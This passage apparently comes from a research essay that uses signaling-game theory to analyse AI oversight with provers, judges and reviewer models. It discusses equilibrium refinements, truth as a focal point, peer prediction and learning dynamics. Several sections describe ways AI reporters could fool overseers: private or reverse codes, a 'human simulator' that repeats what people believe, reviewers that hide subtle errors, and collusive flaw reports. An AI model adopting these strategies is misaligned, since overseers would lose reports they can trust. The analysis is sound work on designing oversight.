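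In the only equilibrium that passes the intuitive criterion, provers with right answers write 17 steps, the fewest that provers with wrong answers would not copy. They earn 1 − 0.34 = 0.66, less than the 0.7 they earned when everyone was silent. Wolitzky describes the same effect in Michael Spence's model of the job market, where workers get too much education to prove their ability. The judge is now always right, but both types of prover are worse off. With three or more types, the intuitive criterion may not single out this kind of equilibrium, and the argument needs D1.

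The reasoning behind these tests also faces an objection that economists call the Stiglitz critique. In the example, the judge believes a six-step argument because a prover with a wrong answer prefers the 0.7 it gets from silence. But if provers with right answers start to write six steps, silence reveals a wrong answer and earns 0. Provers with wrong answers would then write six steps too, for a payoff of 0.64, and the judge would no longer have a reason to believe the argument. Wolitzky argues more generally that if players can make speeches about their deviations, the game should include those speeches and the conclusions that listeners draw from them.

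### Credible claims in a shared language

Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, developed a test that works even when talk is free. He assumes that the players already share a language, so the judge understands an unexpected message, which Farrell calls a neologism, and only has to decide whether to believe it. A set T of prover types is self-signaling if exactly the types in T would earn more than in equilibrium by sending the message "my type is in the set T" and being believed. In that case, the judge should believe the message. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no set is self-signaling.

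With shared interests, babbling fails this test. Suppose the judge rejects every answer but would believe the claim "my answer is right". Making that claim would raise the payoff of a prover with a right answer from 0 to 1 and lower the payoff of a prover with a wrong answer from 1 to 0. Only a prover with a right answer would make the claim, so it is credible. If 70% of answers were right and the judge accepted everything, "my answer is wrong" would be credible for the same reason. But a private code passes the test, because both types of prover already earn 1 under any code that the players understand and so can't gain from a new message.

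When the prover always wants acceptance, the claim "my answer is right" is not credible, because a prover with a wrong answer would gain just as much from making it. No prover gains from admitting that its answer is wrong, because the judge would then reject it. Babbling is therefore neologism-proof, so the test rules out no equilibria in the case that worries an overseer most.

Some games have no neologism-proof equilibrium. One is the Crawford–Sobel game in which the prover wants a score 0.1 above its answer's true quality. The babbling equilibrium, in which the judge always gives 0.5, is not neologism-proof because a prover could claim that its answer's quality is below 0.2. If the judge believed this, it would give 0.1, and exactly the provers with quality below 0.2 would prefer that score to 0.5.

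In the more informative equilibrium, the judge gives a score of 0.15 to provers with quality up to 0.3 and 0.65 to the rest. Suppose a prover could claim a quality above about 0.63. A judge who believed the claim would give about 0.82, and exactly the provers above 0.63 would prefer that to 0.65, so this equilibrium fails too. Chen and colleagues note that every equilibrium fails in the standard version of the game whenever there is more than one equilibrium outcome. However, the new claim can't simply be added to the players' language. Once the best provers used it, the judge would lower the score of those left in the upper group from 0.65 to about 0.47, and more of them would exaggerate.

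People respond to credibility to some extent. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheaptalk games*, had participants play games with a fully revealing equilibrium. Participants played that equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof, and when senders deviated from it, the credibility of the new message predicted how they deviated. Lai and Lim also ran games without a common language, where a new message had to acquire its meaning through play. Such messages disrupted full revelation less often when the equilibrium was neologism-proof. Neologism-proofness therefore has some predictive power even without prior meanings, though these players were human and could reason about each other's motives.

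### No incentive to separate

Chen and colleagues proposed a condition, "no incentive to separate" (NITS), that avoids the problem of nonexistence. An equilibrium satisfies NITS if the lowest type of sender does at least as well as it would if the receiver knew its type. In the Crawford–Sobel game, the lowest type is a prover whose answer has quality 0. With a bias of 0.1, its ideal score is 0.1. Babbling gives it 0.5, which is 0.4 too high, while a judge who knew the answer's quality would give it 0, which is only 0.1 too low. The prover would do better if it could reveal that its answer is worthless, so babbling fails NITS. The equilibrium with two groups passes because it gives this prover 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is.

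For a bias b and evenly distributed quality, the condition takes a simple form. The first group receives a score of half its length ℓ, so the lowest type prefers that score to 0 when

|ℓ/2 − b| ≤ b, or ℓ ≤ 4b

Each group is 4b longer than the one below it, so if the first group is longer than 4b, there is room for another group below it. So only the equilibrium with the most groups satisfies NITS. Chen and colleagues prove this for every Crawford–Sobel game that meets a standard monotonicity condition. Without that condition, at least one equilibrium still satisfies NITS, and several may. In their example with three equally likely qualities of 0, 1/2 and 1 and a bias below 1/4, full revelation and a partly revealing equilibrium both satisfy NITS, but babbling does not.

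NITS is much less helpful when the judge can only accept or reject. If the prover always wants acceptance, a prover with a wrong answer can't gain by revealing that it's wrong, so every equilibrium satisfies NITS. If the prover and judge share interests, it isn't clear which type is the lowest, since neither type wants the judge to mistake it for the other. Treating the prover with a wrong answer as the lowest type would rule out the babbling equilibrium in which the judge accepts everything, but not the one in which it rejects everything.

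A developer could enforce NITS in the scoring game by letting provers prove that their answers are no better than they are, for example by pointing out an error in them. Chen and colleagues show that such evidence removes every equilibrium that fails NITS and adds no new outcomes. Evidence that an answer is at least as good as claimed would achieve more, because it leads to full disclosure, as in evidence games, but it is often harder to produce.

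There is some evidence that learning programs reach the outcome NITS selects. Babichenko and colleagues mention a study in which the sender and receiver were reinforcement learners with quadratic payoffs, like those of the Crawford–Sobel game. The learners converged to the equilibrium best for both. Their rewards reflected how far a score was from the preferred one, which gives learners more gradual feedback than a verdict of accept or reject.

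### A few honest provers and literal judges

Chen and colleagues also justify NITS by changing the game slightly. In one version, which Ying Chen had studied separately, there is a small probability that the prover is honest regardless of its interests and a small probability that the judge takes every message literally. In the other version, the prover receives a small penalty for misreporting its type, as in Navin Kartik's work on lying costs. As these probabilities or penalties shrink to zero, the equilibria of the changed game approach equilibria that satisfy NITS.

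The result holds only for equilibria in which provers with better answers never send lower messages. With lying costs, the judge must also never give a higher message a lower score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some such restriction is necessary in the version with honest and credulous players. Without the restriction, if there are finitely many qualities, messages and scores, every equilibrium of the original game is the limit of some equilibria of the changed game.

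*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) assumes from the start that strategies are monotonic. Under a standard condition, a single informative equilibrium then survives when players repeatedly discard dominated strategies, and best-response dynamics converge to it. Monotonicity is a strong assumption for an oversight game because it excludes codes that reverse the order of the messages.

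In the game with a yes-or-no verdict, any positive share of literal judges removes babbling when interests are shared. Suppose 1% of judges follow the prover's words and the other 99% reject everything. A prover with a right answer earns 0.01 by saying so, instead of 0, and one with a wrong answer loses 0.01 by claiming to be right. Both types therefore strictly prefer to tell the truth, and once they do, the other judges do better by listening.

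A reverse code is much harder to remove. If 1% of judges are literal and 99% use the code, a prover earns 0.99 by speaking in code and 0.01 by speaking plainly. The code remains an equilibrium until half the judges are literal. Mixing a few frozen, literal judges into training can therefore give a prover and judge in an uninformative equilibrium an incentive to start communicating in plain language, but it will not remove a reverse code.

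When the prover always wants acceptance, honest provers help only if there are many of them. Suppose a share h of provers always tell the truth and the rest always claim to be right. A claim is then true with probability

0.3 / [0.3 + 0.7(1 − h)]

This reaches 50% only when h is 4/7, or about 57%. Below that share, the judge still rejects everything and is right 70% of the time. At 60%, it accepts every claim and is right 72% of the time.

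### Refinements derived from learning

The tests so far concern what a judge should conclude from a message it has never received. Other work studies which equilibria players can settle into when they learn from experience. Drew Fudenberg and Kevin He developed such a model in 2018 for signaling games without cheap talk. As Clark and Fudenberg summarize it, senders start with independent beliefs about the replies to different signals, so each sender can use the Gittins index to choose what to try next. The index combines a signal's expected payoff with the value of learning more about it. How much each type of sender experiments then limits what receivers can come to believe about unusual signals.

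Clark and Fudenberg add cheap talk and obtain a stronger refinement. In their model, large populations of senders and receivers are matched at random each round, and inexperienced players replace those who leave. After each meeting, the receiver learns the sender's type. Senders are patient, so they try signals and messages that might prove useful later, and they stop once they have learned enough. The result depends mainly on two further assumptions. Senders play many more rounds than receivers, so a typical receiver meets only experienced senders, who have stopped experimenting. Receivers also start out trusting, and act on a claim about the sender's type unless they have already seen that same claim turn out to be false.

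Clark and Fudenberg prove that play can settle only into a "justified communication equilibrium". A type is justified for a signal if some reasonable pattern of replies would make that type willing to send the signal without making any other type strictly better off. In this equilibrium, every signal has at least one accompanying message that leads the receiver to respond as if it faced only justified types. This resembles the implicit speech behind the intuitive criterion, but senders actually make the speech during learning.

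In the example where a false claim lowers the prover's payoff by 0.5, this refinement removes babbling, as D1 does. A prover with a wrong answer needs at least a 50% chance of acceptance to break even, and any such chance would make a prover with a right answer strictly better off. Only a right answer is therefore justified, so the judge has to accept. If messages have no direct effect on payoffs, Clark and Fudenberg write that the refinement has "no cutting power", and they offer no learning argument against babbling in that case.

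Learning can also preserve an equilibrium that D1 removes. Clark and Fudenberg describe firms of high, medium and low quality that decide whether to hire a worker, who then decides how hard to work. A low-quality firm loses 1 if the worker is lazy, while the better firms lose 4 or 5, so low-quality firms keep trying to hire for much longer. Most experienced workers have therefore met only low-quality firms and put in little effort, while new workers believe a firm's claims and work hard. This mix of workers deters the better firms from hiring, and hiring can nearly stop.

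Something similar could happen with a partly competent judge. If the judge already accepts most right answers and rejects most wrong ones without seeing an argument, provers with wrong answers have more reason to try elaborate arguments than provers with right answers do. The judge would then learn to treat an elaborate argument as evidence that the answer is wrong.

### Do trained networks meet these conditions?

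A prover trained by reinforcement learning experiments differently from the senders in these models. It samples messages from its current policy and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned reward. Unless the developer adds an exploration bonus, training does not reward it for gathering information it could use later, and it may stop trying alternatives before it has learned much about them. The same network also plays both types, so reward for claiming to be right on one question can make it more likely to claim this on every other question, including those where it is wrong. All these tests assume that the prover knows whether its answer is right, which it may not.

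A language model gives almost every message some probability, so very few messages are strictly unexpected. After a rare message, a well-trained judge's belief depends on which provers send it by chance. Suppose provers with right answers send a certain argument r times as often as provers with wrong answers. With a 30% prior that the answer is right, the judge should accept the argument only if 0.3r is at least 0.7, which means r is at least 7/3. When D1 excludes provers with wrong answers, r is in effect infinite, while divinity requires only that r be at least 1. A developer can instead estimate r by sampling the starting model's arguments on questions with known answers.

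The judge must also see enough of these arguments and learn which type of sender made them. Receivers in the learning models find out the sender's type after every meeting, but a judge gets this information only on questions that the developer can grade. The models also describe steady states, in which the population's behavior no longer changes. Garrido-Merchán warns that a player can correctly treat the others as a fixed environment only when they are frozen, not when everyone learns at once.

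The difference in experience between senders and receivers also matters. A prover and a judge that train together see the same number of questions, and Clark and Fudenberg report that they could not derive any interesting restrictions on the outcome when both sides have equally many interactions. Their assumptions would better fit a prover that trains for a long time against a series of fresh judges, each of which the developer replaces after it has seen relatively few arguments.

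Fresh judges would also help preserve the initial trust that the theorem requires. Clark and Fudenberg show that if receivers are skeptical at first and attribute any unusual signal to a bad type, learning can settle into an outcome that even the intuitive criterion rejects. A pretrained language model can interpret "my proof is complete" and may be inclined to accept it, which supports the assumption of initial trust. But because a network generalizes, training on many false proofs may lead it to reject a kind of proof it has never seen fail, whereas the receivers in the signaling model judge each claim by its own record.

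Understanding the words may not be enough for communication either. *Fragile meaning* (2024) reports an experiment in which senders and receivers had identical interests but could not be sure that messages with an obvious meaning were available. In the best equilibria, senders used those messages in their obvious sense, but the participants' behavior was closer to pooling, with receivers ignoring the messages. This tendency was stronger when the safe action was best for a wider range of beliefs.

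## Truth as a focal point

A prover and a judge who share a language still need a reason to expect each other to use it honestly. People who face several equilibria often choose one based on details that don't affect the payoffs. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called an option a focal point if people choose it because it stands out to all of them. If truth stands out in this way, players might settle on an honest equilibrium even when other equilibria give them the same payoffs.

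### Matching without talking

Schelling asked people to write down a positive whole number and try to match someone else's choice. Janssen (1997), in *Focal Points*, reports that two-fifths of them wrote 1. When people named a number without having to match anyone, their answers varied widely. People have no shared favorite number, but they can converge on 1 because it is the smallest positive whole number. Other focal points have less logic behind them. For example, most people who try to match on "heads" or "tails" choose heads.

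In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) ran controlled experiments in which participants tried to give the same answer as each other. They measured success by the probability that two randomly drawn participants matched. According to Janssen, this was 0.80 when participants had to name a car manufacturer, 0.79 for a mountain and 0.51 for a year. A probability of 0.80 means that roughly nine in ten gave the same answer. Participants who answered similar questions without trying to match did much worse, so those who were trying were not just saying the first thing that came to mind.

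Mehta and colleagues distinguish three ways an option can stand out. It may be the first to come to a player's mind, or the one a player expects to come first to the other player's mind. Or a player may look for a selection rule that would produce a match if both players followed it. "Say what is true" could work in any of these ways. The third is the most useful for oversight, because one rule would cover every question, including those the players have never seen.

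### Four premises

The argument that players will coordinate on truth needs four premises:

- The game has several equilibria, and honesty is one of them.
- The players have to settle on one without an agreement.
- All of them can find out what is true.
- The truth stands out more than any particular lie, because there is one true answer and there are usually many false ones.

The first premise fails when the prover always wants acceptance, which is the case that most worries an overseer. A focal point can help players choose among equilibria, but it can't make a strategy stable if a player gains by leaving it. The prover will still make claims that the judge can't check, however prominent the truth is.

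The second premise is doubtful for AI systems that train together. Two copies of one network, given the same question and no randomness, produce the same answer, so they can match on an arbitrary lie that two strangers would not both choose. Players who meet thousands of times in training also have a shared history. Schelling recognized such precedent as a source of focal points, and it favors whatever answer worked before, whether or not it was true.

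Finding out the truth can also be hard, which weakens the third premise. Janssen describes an example by the economist Michael Bacharach in which two people win a prize if they choose the same one of ten wooden blocks. Two blocks are yellow and eight are red, and one of the red blocks has a wavy grain that people may overlook. If both choose yellow, they match half the time. A player who notices the grain could choose the wavy block, which is unique, but the two match only if the other player noticed the grain too. The wavy block is the better choice only when the other player is more than 50% likely to have noticed it.

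Rewarding reviewers for agreement can discourage them from reporting subtle errors in a proof. Suppose two reviewers earn a reward for giving the same verdict, and one finds an error. It expects the other to report the error if it finds it, and thinks there is a 40% chance that it has. Reporting the error then produces a match 40% of the time, while saying "no error" produces one 60% of the time, so the reviewer does better by keeping quiet. The harder an error is to find, the stronger this incentive becomes.

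As for the fourth premise, truth has less of an advantage when there are only two answers. David Gauthier considered two people who want to meet at one of two London stations, St Pancras or Marylebone. One is coming from Leicester, and more trains from there run to St Pancras, so St Pancras is the salient option. Gauthier argued in 1975 that rational players who can either seek the salient option or ignore it should both seek it. Margaret Gilbert replied that both seeking the non-salient option would work just as well. The reverse code from the passport game is a non-salient option of this kind, so any advantage honesty has over it must come from the players' habits.

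### What a human would believe

Truth also competes with simple rules that apply to every question. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the most troublesome of these in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report on how to get an AI system to tell people what it knows. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The developer trains a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. But a thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

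The developer can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer. One reporter that does well in training translates the information inside the system into plain language. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Both report that the diamond is there when the video shows it and nobody has tampered with the camera. After the theft, the first reports that the diamond is gone and the second that it is still there. Both receive the same reward in training, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry that the human simulator may be easier to learn.

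"Say what a human would believe" has most of the properties that make truth a candidate focal point. It gives one answer to each question, players can follow it without agreeing to beforehand, and it covers new questions. It is also easier to follow than "say what is true" whenever predicting people's beliefs is easier than establishing the facts. If the training labels contain human mistakes, a human simulator also scores higher than an honest reporter. When people mislabel 2% of the questions, a reporter that always tells the truth agrees with 98% of the labels, while a perfect simulator agrees with all of them.

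A prover and a judge could both settle on the rule of favoring what people already believe. If the judge learns from human verdicts, it will seldom reject the claims of a prover that repeats those beliefs. Both players do well on those verdicts, but the prover tells people nothing new.

### Players who want different things

Schelling's examples mostly concern players who care only about matching. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, studied what happens when the players also slightly prefer different outcomes. They asked people in Chicago to imagine choosing between the Sears Tower and a much less famous building nearby. When both players would get $100 for matching at either place, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, so two people drawn at random would match 82% of the time.

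In another version, one player would get $100 and the other $101 for matching at the Sears Tower, with the amounts reversed at the other building. Only about 60% of 99 people now chose the tower, although the extra dollar was small compared with the $100 they would lose by not matching. If players in both positions chose the tower at that rate, they would match 52% of the time, barely more often than by tossing coins.

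Players seem to fail to coordinate partly because they give way to each other. Suppose two players choose X or Y, and X stands out because it comes first. If both choose X, the first player gets 5 and the second gets 5.1. If both choose Y, the amounts are reversed. A first player who expects the second to try to get 5.1 chooses X, and a second player who reasons the same way chooses Y, so their choices don't match.

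van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, found evidence of this reasoning among 142 students, with coordination rates in this game similar to those of Crawford and colleagues. Each student had to justify a choice in writing to a teammate. With equal payoffs, many started from the labels and looked for a choice that both sides could make. With unequal payoffs, most wrote about the money and assumed that others would be drawn to their own higher payoff. Larger prizes don't necessarily help either. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes increased coordination on the salient label when payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal.

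An advocate and a critic have payoffs of this kind if they earn most of their reward by agreeing and a small bonus when the verdict favors their own side. The human experiments suggest that the bonus could matter more than its size implies. However, those experiments tested single choices, and players who get repeated feedback might learn to match each other's choices.

Opposed debaters before a fixed judge are not trying to coordinate, and a debater who expects an honest opponent has no reason to be honest unless honesty also wins. Janssen notes that zero-sum games leave no scope for collaboration and often reward being unpredictable. The focal-point argument therefore applies better to a helpful prover and a trained judge, or to several reporters whose rewards depend on agreement. A reward that debaters share, like the traveler's bonus, may make a lie a focal point.

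### Paying reporters for agreement

Peer prediction is the most direct test of whether truth is focal. It pays people or AI systems according to how their reports compare with others', so it needs no record of the right answers. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) gives the example of hospitals that label medical images when nobody knows the true diagnosis. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the first such mechanism in 2005.

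Suppose two reporters review an AI system's answers and say "yes" if an answer is right and "no" if it is wrong. Half of the answers are right. Each reporter reaches the correct conclusion 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Each earns 1 when their reports agree and 0 otherwise. Two honest reporters agree when both are correct or both are mistaken, which happens with probability

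0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

The table gives the average payoff of both reporters for each pair of rules.

| First reporter | Second is honest | Second says the opposite | Second always says yes | Second always says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Says the opposite | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always says yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Always says no | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Honesty is an equilibrium, because a reporter whose partner is honest earns 0.68 by being honest too and less by doing anything else. But always saying "yes" is also an equilibrium, and each reporter earns 1 in it. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) points out that when all the others report one fixed value, a reporter who says something else matches nobody and earns nothing.

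For truth to work as a focal point, each reporter also has to be fairly confident that the other is honest. Let h be the probability that a reporter's partner is honest, and suppose a dishonest partner always says "yes". A reporter who thinks an answer is wrong earns 0.68h on average by saying "no" and 0.32h + (1 − h) by saying "yes". Saying "no" therefore earns more only when h is above 1/1.36, or about 74%.

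Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser thought that the honest equilibrium would probably be focal, because participants have little ability to communicate and many prefer to be honest. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested that view with 1,988 online participants in *Trick or Treat* and found little support for it.

In the game's story, children visit one of two equally likely houses at Halloween without knowing which. At one house 20% of the candies are M&M's, at the other 70%, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives a random candy, then tells a clown its kind. The clown can't check the reports and pays according to how they compare. The instructions avoided words such as "lying" and explained that players could claim to have either candy. Groups of three or four played the same game for 20 or 30 rounds. Players could see a summary of the others' past reports but couldn't talk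 to each other. Each player received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round.

Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules, with just over 100 games for each. They used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy from the sequence of candies and reports.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay in uninformative equilibria | Games ending in such an equilibrium | Games ending in the honest one |
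|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, "M&M's" pays best | $0.91 | $1.50 if all say "M&M's", $1.20 if all say "gummy bears" | About 46% on "M&M's" | About 5% |
| Three players, both answers pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 for either answer | 36% on "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
| Four players, unanimity is not stable | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players and $0.90 for a lone dissenter | Under 5% | None |
| Four players, unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

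Under the first rule, the share of games in which everyone always said "M&M's" started at 8% and rose as players noticed that this was profitable. The second rule made the two fixed answers equally profitable, which was meant to leave players unsure which to choose. They converged on "gummy bears" anyway. Gummy bears made up 55% of all candies, so players who reported honestly named them slightly more often from the start, and some players explained afterward that they had deliberately followed this majority instead of reporting honestly.

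The last two rules give better evidence about whether truth is a focal point. They made the uninformative equilibria unstable, hard to find or unprofitable, and players mostly avoided them. But removing a competing focal point did not make honesty focal. No game converged to the honest equilibrium, although 16% to 20% of individual players were honest throughout. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random reporting.

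In a fifth treatment, people played alone for a fixed $0.90 per round, and two-thirds of them reported every candy truthfully. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) concludes that peer prediction reduced honesty, because it gave people a reason to coordinate on false reports when many would have been honest without any incentive. But the people on fixed pay also could not see anyone else's reports, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payment rule.

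*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds two objections. Reporting a candy takes almost no effort, whereas real reviewers may need an incentive to do the work. The participants also knew the payoffs but had not been told that honesty was an equilibrium, which someone running a real survey would have good reason to point out. The experiment therefore shows that truth did not become focal on its own in this setting. Telling players about the honest equilibrium or giving them a history of honest play might change the result.

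### Scoring across questions and checking some answers

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013) proposed a better payment rule, which can remove the reward for giving every question the same answer by comparing reports across several questions. A reporter earns 1 if its report on a shared question agrees with its partner's, and loses 1 if its report on one question agrees with its partner's report on a different question. Neither reporter knows in advance which questions will be used for the reward and which for the penalty.

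In the example with two reviewers, honest reporters agree on different questions half the time by chance, so they score 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 on average. Reporters who always say "yes" agree on every shared question and on every pair of different questions, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. A reporter whose partner always says "yes" scores 0 on average whatever rule it follows. The uninformative equilibrium therefore remains, but a reporter loses nothing on average by deviating from it.

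Reporters who always say the opposite of what they think also score 0.18. According to the 2016 paper on making truth-telling focal, honesty scores at least as high as any other equilibrium under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, but one dishonest equilibrium ties with it. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* explains the general reason. These rules in effect reward the mutual information between reports, or how much one report reveals about the other. Distorting a report can't increase this information, but swapping "yes" and "no" doesn't reduce it.

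Questions with more than two possible answers need a different definition of agreement, because one reviewer's "good" and another's "excellent" may both indicate that the answer under review is sound. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder et al., 2016) counts two reports as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Honest reporting then earns at least as much as any other strategy, and strictly more than any strategy that ignores the evidence.

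This guarantee assumes that reporters base their answers on the evidence the designer intends. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* acknowledges that coordinating on another signal, if they can, may score higher than honesty. One such signal is the answer a human would believe. Suppose both AI reporters can predict this answer perfectly, and it is "yes" half the time and correct 70% of the time. If both repeat it, they agree on every shared question and on half of the pairs of different questions, so they score 0.5, compared with 0.18 if both are honest. A reporter who switches to honesty alone agrees with its partner on only 62% of shared questions and scores 0.12.

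Occasional checks against the right answer can break these equilibria if the reward is high enough. Suppose the developer checks a random 5% of questions, pays R for each correct report on them, and uses the peer score for the rest. Take the equilibrium where both reporters always say "yes" and earn 1 for agreement. A reporter who turns honest raises its accuracy from 50% to 80% but lowers its rate of agreement from 100% to 50%. It gains when

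0.05 × 0.3 × R > 0.95 × 0.5

so R has to be above about 32. The last two columns of the table show the R needed to make a lone reporter switch to honesty from each equilibrium.

| Both reporters | Pay for agreement | Score across questions | R needed with pay for agreement | R needed with score across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are honest | 0.68 | 0.18 | None | None |
| Say the opposite | 0.68 | 0.18 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
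| Always say yes | 1 | 0 | 31.7 | Any positive amount |
| Say what a human would believe | 1 | 0.5 | 72.2 | 72.2 |

Checks and scoring across questions therefore work well together against fixed answers. Checks also break the tie between honesty and its opposite, which scoring across questions cannot do alone. It is much harder to stop a reporter from repeating human beliefs, because a reporter that stops gains only 10 percentage points in accuracy.

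Even 72.2 is too optimistic, because it assumes that the developer can check a random sample. In practice, developers can check the questions that people can answer, and human beliefs tend to be right on those questions. If people are right on every question that the developer can check, the human simulator passes every check and no reward is large enough. To distinguish the simulator from an honest reporter, the developer needs questions that people would get wrong but whose answers the developer can establish some other way, such as by staging a theft from the vault.

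The calculation also assumes that the reporters make mistakes independently. If they are copies of one network, they may agree 100% of the time because they share the same errors. Honesty then earns as much reward as repeating human beliefs, but agreement is no longer evidence that the reports are correct.

### A bribe that costs nothing

An outsider can also use a conditional payment to move players away from a truthful focal point. In 2014, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed SchellingCoin as a way to supply a blockchain with facts about the outside world, such as a currency's price. A blockchain is a shared ledger with no central authority that could be trusted to look up the price. In SchellingCoin, many participants submit the price independently, and those close to the median earn a reward. Each expects the others to report the real price because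 it is the obvious value to match.

Buterin later described an attack on such schemes, the "P + epsilon" bribe. In a simplified yes-or-no version, each voter earns P for voting with the majority. An attacker promises to pay P plus a small amount, epsilon, to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins. With P at 10 and epsilon at 1, a voter faces these payoffs:

| Voter's choice | The true answer wins | The false answer wins |
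|---|---|---|
| Vote for the true answer | 10 | 0 |
| Vote for the false answer, no bribe | 0 | 10 |
| Vote for the false answer, with the bribe | 11 | 10 |

Without the bribe, both unanimous outcomes are equilibria, and truth can be the focal point. With the bribe, a voter whose vote won't decide the result earns more by voting for the false answer, whichever answer wins. If everyone votes this way, the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing. The attacker only has to convince voters that it could pay, and for 100 voters a deposit of 1,100 would be enough.

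The truth is as salient as before, but voting for it is no longer the most profitable choice. Voters who value honesty at more than epsilon would refuse the bribe when they expect the truth to win, but the attacker could offer a larger one at no extra cost as long as enough others accept.

A developer could create the same incentive by accident. Suppose several AI reviewers each earn 10 for agreeing with the majority about whether an answer has a flaw. To encourage vigilance, the developer pays 11 to any reviewer who reports a flaw that the majority missed, without checking that the flaw is real. Each reviewer then does best to report a flaw in every answer. Once they all do so, no reviewer disagrees with the majority and the developer never pays the bonus, so the payment records would not reveal the cause. Paying the bonus only for confirmed flaws removes the problem but requires the kind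 of check that peer scoring was meant to avoid.

### How much biased model advisers reveal

Language models may be more inclined than Gao's players to start from the truth. Some evidence comes from the benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, in which models acted as advisers in the Crawford–Sobel game. Every model stated the exact number it had been given when it had no bias. In equilibrium, an adviser with a positive bias reveals only a range. The table compares how much advisers reveal in the most informative equilibrium with the average for seven of the eight models, on a scale where 1 is full revelation.

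| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as the equilibrium predicts, and the gap grew with the bias. They very consistently reported the number plus the bias, so a receiver who takes the report literally will guess too high. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite earlier work in which people playing laboratory versions of the game also tended to reveal more than the equilibrium predicts.

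Confusion about the game doesn't seem to explain the result for the more capable models. When asked which guess each side would prefer, the reasoning models answered correctly in 41 of 45 cases. Some could also describe the equilibrium. When told that the equilibrium had two more ranges than is mathematically possible, Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave a range from the correct equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. Other models almost never did.

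The models had nothing to gain from vagueness, because the receiver in the benchmark was a statistical procedure that learned how each model's messages related to the true numbers. With this receiver, an adviser that reveals everything loses the square of its bias, which is 0.0144 at a bias of 0.12. An adviser that reports only which of the two equilibrium ranges contains the number loses that amount plus the receiver's average error, or about 0.050. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the equilibrium had, the models' losses rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

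Revealing the number was therefore both the natural response and the better strategy, so the benchmark can't distinguish habitual honesty from good play. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say they would next test a game that rewards vagueness. A prover with a wrong answer is in such a game when the judge can only accept or reject, because the prover loses as soon as the judge learns the truth.

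## How learning dynamics choose between signaling equilibria

A model that starts out honest may not stay honest when trained with rewards. The result depends on the learning rule and the starting point. We can work out both effects exactly in the smallest signaling games.

### Gradient ascent in the passport game

Let x be the probability that the sender says "go" when the passport will arrive, and y the probability that it says "go" when the passport won't. Let r be the probability that the traveler books Bali after hearing "go", and t the probability that she books after hearing "stay". The two states are equally likely, so the players' shared payoff is

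½[xr + (1 − x)t] + ½[1 − yr − (1 − y)t] = ½[1 + (x − y)(r − t)]

The difference S = x − y measures how much the sender's words depend on the state, and R = r − t measures how much the traveler's decision depends on the words. Both are 1 in the plain code, −1 in the reverse code and 0 under babbling.

Suppose both players follow the gradient, so each changes its probabilities in small steps in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. The payoff changes with x at the rate R/2 and with y at the rate −R/2, so S grows at the rate R. In the same way, R grows at the rate S. After training for a time τ, starting from S₀ and R₀,

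S + R = (S₀ + R₀) exp(τ)

S − R = (S₀ − R₀) exp(−τ)

The sum grows and the difference shrinks, so babbling is a saddle point. The players approach it only if S₀ + R₀ is exactly zero. Otherwise, they end at the plain code if S₀ + R₀ is positive and at the reverse code if it is negative. Keeping probabilities between 0 and 1 doesn't change which code they end at, because no probability reaches 0 or 1 while S and R have opposite signs.

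For example, suppose the sender says "go" 60% of the time when the passport will arrive and 40% of the time when it won't, so S₀ is 0.2. If the traveler leans slightly toward the reverse code, with R₀ at −0.1, S₀ + R₀ is positive and she learns the plain code. If R₀ is −0.3, the sum is negative and the sender learns the reverse code. A pair that starts very close to babbling still moves away from it, but takes longer. Raising S + R from 0.001 to 1 takes about 7 units of time, and each tenfold reduction in the starting value adds about 2.3 units. If the pair starts exactly at babbling, random noise in training pushes it toward one code or the other.

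Relative learning speed also affects which code the players reach. If the sender takes steps of size α and the receiver steps of size β, they reach the plain code when S₀√β + R₀√α is positive and the reverse code when it is negative, so the slower learner's habit counts for more. With S₀ at 0.1 and R₀ at −0.5, they reach the reverse code if they learn equally fast. If the receiver learns 100 times as fast, the sender's habit counts ten times as much and they reach the plain code. A developer who wants to keep ordinary meanings can slow the learning of whichever player has the more reliable English.

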